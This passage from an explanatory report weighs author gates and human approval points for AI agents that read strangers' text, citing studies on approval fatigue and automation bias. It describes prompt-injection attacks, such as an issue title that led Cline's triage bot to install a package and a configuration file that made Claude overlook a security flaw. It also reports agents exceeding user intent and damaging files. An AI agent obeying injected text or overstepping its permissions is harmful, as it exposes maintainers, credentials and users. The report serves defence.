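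The conflict is greater for other agents. An employer can't require applicants to have worked there before, and a review site needs opinions from customers who haven't posted before. These operators can limit repeat submissions, for example by accepting one application per person per job, but their agents still have to read strangers' text. A support desk can more easily require a customer account, though this shuts out people who need help logging in.

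No controlled study seems to have compared attacks on similar projects with and without author gates, or measured how many honest users give up when a gate stops them. The gate in GitInject blocked all nine attacks because the researchers sent every one from an excluded account. The survey by Ogenrwot and colleagues shows that gates are common, but not that they prevent attacks. The evidence on rate limits is no better, and the calculations above are reliable only if their assumptions hold.

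There is still a strong case for gates where an agent has dangerous powers, because an agent that never reads a stranger's text can't follow instructions in it. For public services, restricting what the agent can do makes more sense than restricting who can use it. A project could let anyone start a narrow bot that labels issues, but let only trusted accounts start the agent that changes code. A newcomer would still get a quick response, and the coding agent would read the newcomer's report only after a separate check.

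## Where to place human approval

A project that lets anyone start its labelling bot but protects its coding agent needs a check between the two, and the obvious choice is a person. That person could give approval before the coding agent runs, before it takes a consequential action, or before its result becomes public. The operator could also let the agent finish, then have someone review the result with the power to undo it.

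### Four approval points on the triage bot

The table compares these options for the broad triage bot, which can run shell commands and change the project's code.

| Approval point | What the maintainer sees | What a refusal prevents | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The stranger's issue | Everything, including the model bill | Nothing |
| Before a consequential action | The command or change the bot proposes | That action | The model has read the issue, and the bot has taken any steps that needed no approval |
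| Before publication | The draft label, comment or code change | Leaks and misleading replies on the public page | The bot has run its commands on the machine |
| Afterwards | The published result and the log | Nothing, though the maintainer can reverse some of it | Everything, and people or other agents may have acted on the result |

The attack on Cline's triage bot shows why the placement of approval matters. A maintainer asked to approve the run would have seen an issue title that looked like an error message but contained an instruction to install a package. A maintainer asked to approve the installation would have seen a package address that appeared to belong to Cline's own project, and many people would have approved it. Approval just before the bot posted its comment would have come too late, because the attacker's code could already have altered the shared cache, and the draft comment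 might have looked normal. After the attack, the maintainers could replace the stolen credentials but couldn't remove the unauthorised release from users' machines.

Companies that sell agent software mostly offer the second option. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the common design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version also lets the person change the details of an action or add information before it goes ahead. A maintainer could then correct a triage bot's proposed change instead of just rejecting it.

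### Why approving a run restores the risk

Requiring approval before a run prevents every attack for as long as the maintainer withholds approval, because an agent that never starts can't leak a credential or write a misleading review. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the maintainer approves the run, the agent has the same powers and reads the same text as it would have without the approval step. They therefore left run approval out of their comparison of defences and treated it as a different service, in which outsiders get an automated review only after a person has looked at their contribution.

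Approval stops an attack only if the maintainer notices it. GitHub's page doesn't display the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found, so an approval screen should show exactly what the agent will read. The maintainer may still miss an attack that is visible. In GitInject, the configuration file that made Claude overlook a security flaw was visible in the pull request, but its note about review responsibilities looked like normal project housekeeping.

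Requiring approval before an action gives the reviewer an easier decision. A maintainer who sees that a labelling bot has requested permission to send a file to an unknown server can refuse without working out which sentence in the issue caused the request.

For projects that accept outside pull requests, Isbarov and colleagues suggest having a person review any change that an AI reviewer has approved. This only helps if the person reads the code itself, because a manipulated AI reviewer will report that the code is fine.

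### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose a project receives 200 issues a day, and a maintainer takes two minutes to read each one and decide whether the bot may run. That takes 6.7 hours a day, and the maintainer could probably have labelled the issues by hand in that time. Now suppose the bot can label issues freely and needs approval only for more powerful write actions, such as changing code. If 5% of issues require approval, the maintainer spends 20 minutes a day on ten requests.

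The shorter queue is safe only if the bot can't do much harm in the other 95% of runs, so the operator first has to limit its powers.

Asking about every action would take even longer than asking about every run. If each of the 200 runs involves 20 actions and the maintainer spends ten seconds on each action, the 4,000 requests take about 11 hours, most of it spent on harmless steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 32 of the 4,000 actions would be irreversible, and reviewing only those would take about an hour at two minutes each. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system, and they came from many kinds of agent.

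*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day for approval with one that sends 500. With 500, the reviewer has much less attention for each request and may start approving them out of habit, so asking for more approvals may not make the system safer.

When public text triggers the agent, strangers can also use up the maintainer's review time. A hundred hostile issues that each lead to a request for a write action would take 200 minutes to review. A rate limit on runs limits the reviewer's workload as well as the bill. Requests that nobody answers should expire without the action going ahead, because an attacker can post when the maintainers are asleep.

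### How often people refuse

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Careful reviewers would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

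Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share of commands blocked by only about 0.6 percentage points.

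These results probably underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers were in an environment set up for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support making its automated check the default. The drop over a session is still worrying, and the artificial setting is a weaker explanation for it because the setting stayed the same throughout.

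Anthropic's data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

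Approval prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved everything in advance and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. A prompt typically showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

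People refuse more often when they can see the consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

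One group decided whether to approve or reject every action, and still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the tasks. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Between 32% and 35% allowed each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work file.

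A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. They approved 46.1% of those seven.

The third group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they saw. Their rules and decisions together blocked about 40% of all unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action.

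This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts will make people more careful. The second and third groups saw about ten or eleven prompts each instead of 18, and neither was stricter. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the first group may not have had time to get tired. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. The unnecessary actions were mostly meant to be helpful, and people might be quicker to refuse an obvious attack.

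In the earlier example of a public bot, 500 attempts at a 0.5% success rate had a 92% chance of at least one success. If every harmful action also needs approval from someone who refuses 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, the chance falls only to about 89%. With a reviewer who refuses 60%, like Yan's first group, it falls to about 63%. A real maintainer would probably become suspicious after refusing several similar requests, which would reduce these figures.

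### Recruiters with AI recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. It matters most for agents like the résumé screener, where a person often makes the final decision but sees the agent's recommendation first.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level, and Dell'Acqua checked their answers against test results. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI whose recommendations were always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was.

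Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate made less accurate judgments than those given one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters, so hiring experts to supervise an agent may not solve the problem.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A reviewer can follow the AI or put in effort *C* to get the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than *C*. As the AI improves, fewer cases seem worth checking, and its remaining mistakes get through.

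Attacks on a triage bot are rare, but checking its requests can still be worth the expense when the possible loss is large. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile and a two-minute check costs $2 of someone's time. If a hostile request could cause a loss of $155,000, the low estimate for the theft from Grok's wallet, the average loss per request is $15.50. A check that catches 13.6% of hostile requests would save about $2.11 on average, slightly more than it costs. If the only possible harm were a wrong label that costs $5 to correct, the same check would save almost nothing.

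In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations that favoured certain racial groups. They gave 528 online participants, most of them not professional recruiters, four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were similarly qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

Without AI recommendations, participants favoured white applicants for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them.

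The design made it easy to follow the AI, because the four suitable applicants were so similar that its recommendation could break the tie. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone clearly worse. But a recruiter's shortlist often contains many similar applicants, and a small advantage can decide who gets an interview.

AI can improve hiring when people make the final decision. In a randomised field experiment with 36,862 applicants, reported in *Better Together* (2025), adding an AI interview before the recruiter's review raised the final-interview pass rate by 20 percentage points. The managers conducting those interviews did not know which process had selected each applicant. The AI interview gave recruiters new information about applicants, so the result doesn't show that recruiters could spot a bad recommendation.

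None of these three studies tested applicants who tried to manipulate the AI. If an applicant raises their score this way, automation bias makes a recruiter less likely to correct it. A recruiter who checks only the top 20 résumés also can't help the honest applicant who dropped to 21st place. Employers could reduce both problems by having recruiters assess some résumés, including low-ranked ones, before seeing the scores.

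### When approval is worth relying on

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to understand. Payments are a good example, since a person can check the recipient and amount before the money is sent. Approval is less useful for applying labels, because a maintainer can correct a wrong one later. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness.

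Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to decisions that seem important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Habit is a serious objection to relying on human approval even when prompts are rare, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless payments may not look closely at the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test cases and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and barring them from approving work that benefits them. A large company could do this, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone has no other reviewers to share the work.

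Human approval may also be unreliable because the reviewer may depend on the agent's own account. A steered agent can describe a harmful action as routine, and approval prompts in general can mislead the people who read them. Anthropic faced the same problem with its automated check, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers could get a similar view if ordinary software, not the model, filled in details such as the payment's recipient or the list of changed files. Without the agent's explanation, though, they might take longer to understand an unusual but legitimate request.

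*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be reversed and let users rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one action at a time. For a public bot, a maintainer who spots an attack should be able to stop the run and block the attacker, because refusing a single command leaves the hostile text in the agent's context.

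An automated check did far better than human approval in Anthropic's experiment, and some people would replace human approval with one. In the company's earlier tests, however, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An operator can use the automated check for most actions and have a person decide on the few that could cause lasting damage.

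Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer watching it work to approving each action. They let it run without approval prompts in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising it. This approach won't work for a triage bot that starts at three in the morning, when nobody is there to interrupt it. Its operator has to require approval for risky actions and let the bot run unattended only for actions that someone can undo the next day.
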